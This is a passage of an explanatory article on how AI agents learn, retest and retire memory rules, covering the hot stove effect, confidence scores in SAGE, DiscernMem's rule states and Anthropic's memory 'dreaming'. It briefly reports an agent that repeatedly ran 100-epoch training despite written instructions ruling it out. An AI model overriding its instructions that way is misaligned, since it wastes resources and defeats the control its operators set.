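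The company can restore the comparison by withholding the rule from a random share of reports. Suppose the rule still raises success from 60% to 80%, and the company withholds it from one report in ten. By the earlier formula, adjusted for groups of unequal size, the company needs about 41 reports without the rule and 370 with it to detect the difference. An even split needs only 82 of each, but it results in about 16 extra failures, compared with 8 when the rule is withheld from one report in ten.

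If the company keeps withholding the rule after that to check whether it still works, it will have about two extra failures per 100 reports for as long as the rule remains useful. When a failure would be expensive, the company can compare results with and without the rule in a test copy of the software.

### Rules that prevent their own correction

A rule that tells an agent to avoid something is harder to correct, because the agent stops collecting the evidence that could refute it. Denrell and March (2001) call this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They show that learners who repeat what succeeded become biased against options that at first look worse than they are, especially new and risky ones. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* (Fujikawa) traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump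 on one again, even a cold one.

Suppose the accounts software has a bulk upload that works for 80% of reports, while the agent's usual method works for 60%. If the agent bans any method after one failure, it has a one-in-five chance of banning the bulk upload on the first try, and will almost certainly ban it eventually if it keeps using it. After that, the agent would get no more results that could show the ban was a mistake. If the bulk upload instead worked only 40% of the time but succeeded on the first try, the agent would keep using it and soon see it fail, which would correct the mistake of trusting it.

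The bias remains even if the agent uses an option less often instead of avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example with payoffs that average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries the option twice, then ten more times if the average is positive but only once more if it is negative. The learner's final estimate averages −0.14 and is negative 59% of the time. An initial average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 after ten more tries, whereas an initial average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. Giving recent results more weight, as exponential decay does, doesn't remove the bias.

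Decay can still help if it depends on time rather than use, because a banned option is never used and the evidence against it would otherwise never age. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) recommends lowering an agent's confidence in a belief over time if nothing confirms it, and retiring untested beliefs after a set period. The agent would then occasionally try the banned option again.

Most bans are probably justified, though, so most retests will fail. Denrell and March warn that protections against the hot stove effect make learners persist longer with options that really are bad. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent that ran machine-learning experiments and whose written instructions ruled out training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) because that had already failed. It tried 100 epochs at least six times anyway, each time reasoning that the context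 was different.

A retesting schedule would prevent such repetition. For example, the agent could retest a ban after 10 opportunities to use the forbidden option and double the wait after every failure. That comes to six retests in the first 1,000 opportunities. A software update or a new model would be a good reason to retest sooner.

### Confidence scores

*Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes SAGE, a system that learns rules about how to train language models for particular tasks. Each rule starts with a confidence score of 0.6. Whenever an experiment uses the rule, a model judges whether the rule was useful, useless or harmful. SAGE adds 0.1 to the score if the rule was judged useful, subtracts 0.1 if useless and halves the score if harmful. It deletes a rule if its score falls below 0.2.

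A harmful result therefore lowers the score of a well-supported rule more than that of a new one. It cuts a score of 1.0 to 0.5, which cancels five confirmations, whereas a downvote in ExpeL cancels only one upvote. If a rule is useful 90% of the time and harmful 10% of the time, its score tends to settle around 1.8, and four harmful results in a row would delete it. If it becomes harmful 30% of the time, its score settles near 0.5, and two in a row would delete it. This should remove a declining rule fairly quickly if the model judges harm correctly. A rule that no experiment uses keeps its score indefinitely.

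In the learning phase, 74 of 228 verdicts did not confirm the rule being judged, but SAGE deleted only 2 of its 73 rules and merged 25 others into similar ones. On nine new tasks, SAGE achieved 15.6% of the possible improvement in a single round with its stored experience, compared with 3.2% without it. The test compared using all of the stored experience with using none, and SAGE didn't update the scores during it, so the gain doesn't show that the scoring helped.

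### Provisional, active and inactive rules

*Remembering Is Not Enough* (Hao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes DiscernMem, which retests a rule after a team of agents uses it. DiscernMem runs the task again with only that rule, then once more with no rules for comparison. The difference between the two scores is the rule's effect on that task.

A new rule is provisional, and agents can use it while DiscernMem collects evidence. It becomes active after at least two tasks if its average effect is positive and no single effect is negative. It becomes inactive after at least three tasks if its average effect is negative, at least two effects are negative and none is positive. An active rule becomes inactive when its last three effects are all negative. DiscernMem keeps inactive rules but doesn't give them to agents. If an agent later proposes the same rule and a new test shows a benefit, the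 rule becomes provisional again. A reworded rule also starts as provisional, with an empty record.

Requiring three negative effects in a row protects good rules from bad luck, but it removes harmful rules slowly. A rule that does harm on 30% of tasks would last about 51 tasks on average. DiscernMem also has a hot stove problem because it can add conditions under which agents should avoid a rule but never removes them, so later successes can't overturn a condition that is too broad.

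DiscernMem had the highest average score on three multi-agent systems, by 0.7, 0.5 and 4.3 points, but each result came from a single run. On planning tasks with one of the systems, it scored 29.2, compared with 16.4 without memory, a figure Hao and colleagues took from earlier work. Their own software scored 26.4 without any rules, so the rules probably added about 3 points there, not 13. No experiment tested the method without its three states, so their contribution is unknown. The method also works only where a program can repeat and score the task, which isn't possible for most real payments.

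Making a rule inactive has an advantage over deleting it, because the conditions it suited can return and because an agent can relearn a deleted rule from the trajectories that remain. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, keep the full evidence for every rule they retire, including why it failed. They tested their method on forecasts for five US stocks, using rules learned from 2013–2016 data. In 2017, the agent predicted the direction of prices correctly 51.2% of the time without rules, 46.3% with every rule it had learned, and 56.5% when other models retired bad rules and decided which of the rest to apply. They didn't test separately whether keeping the old evidence helped. Prices also mostly rose throughout the period, so the experiment was a limited test of changing conditions.

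### Anthropic's "dreaming"

Some commercial systems now review an agent's memory between tasks. Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a feature, still in research preview, in which Claude reads an existing memory and the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. Claude then writes a new memory that merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds any new patterns. This takes a few minutes to a few hours.

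Using the latest value makes sense when a tool has changed, as when "attendees" became "guests". It is riskier for a rule that works most of the time, since the latest session may have failed by chance. The documentation gives no minimum amount of evidence for replacing an entry, though developers can tell Claude what to focus on or leave unchanged.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), which announced dreaming in May, reports that agents at the legal AI company Harvey completed about six times as many tasks with the feature in Harvey's own tests. It doesn't give the number of tasks or the original completion rate, which must have been below 17% for a sixfold increase to be possible.

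Developers can let dreaming update an agent's memory automatically or review the changes first. Review seems wise, given how much accuracy agents lost in the earlier experiments when models repeatedly rewrote their memories. Dreaming leaves the original memory intact, so developers can test the agent with each version on held-out tasks before choosing one.
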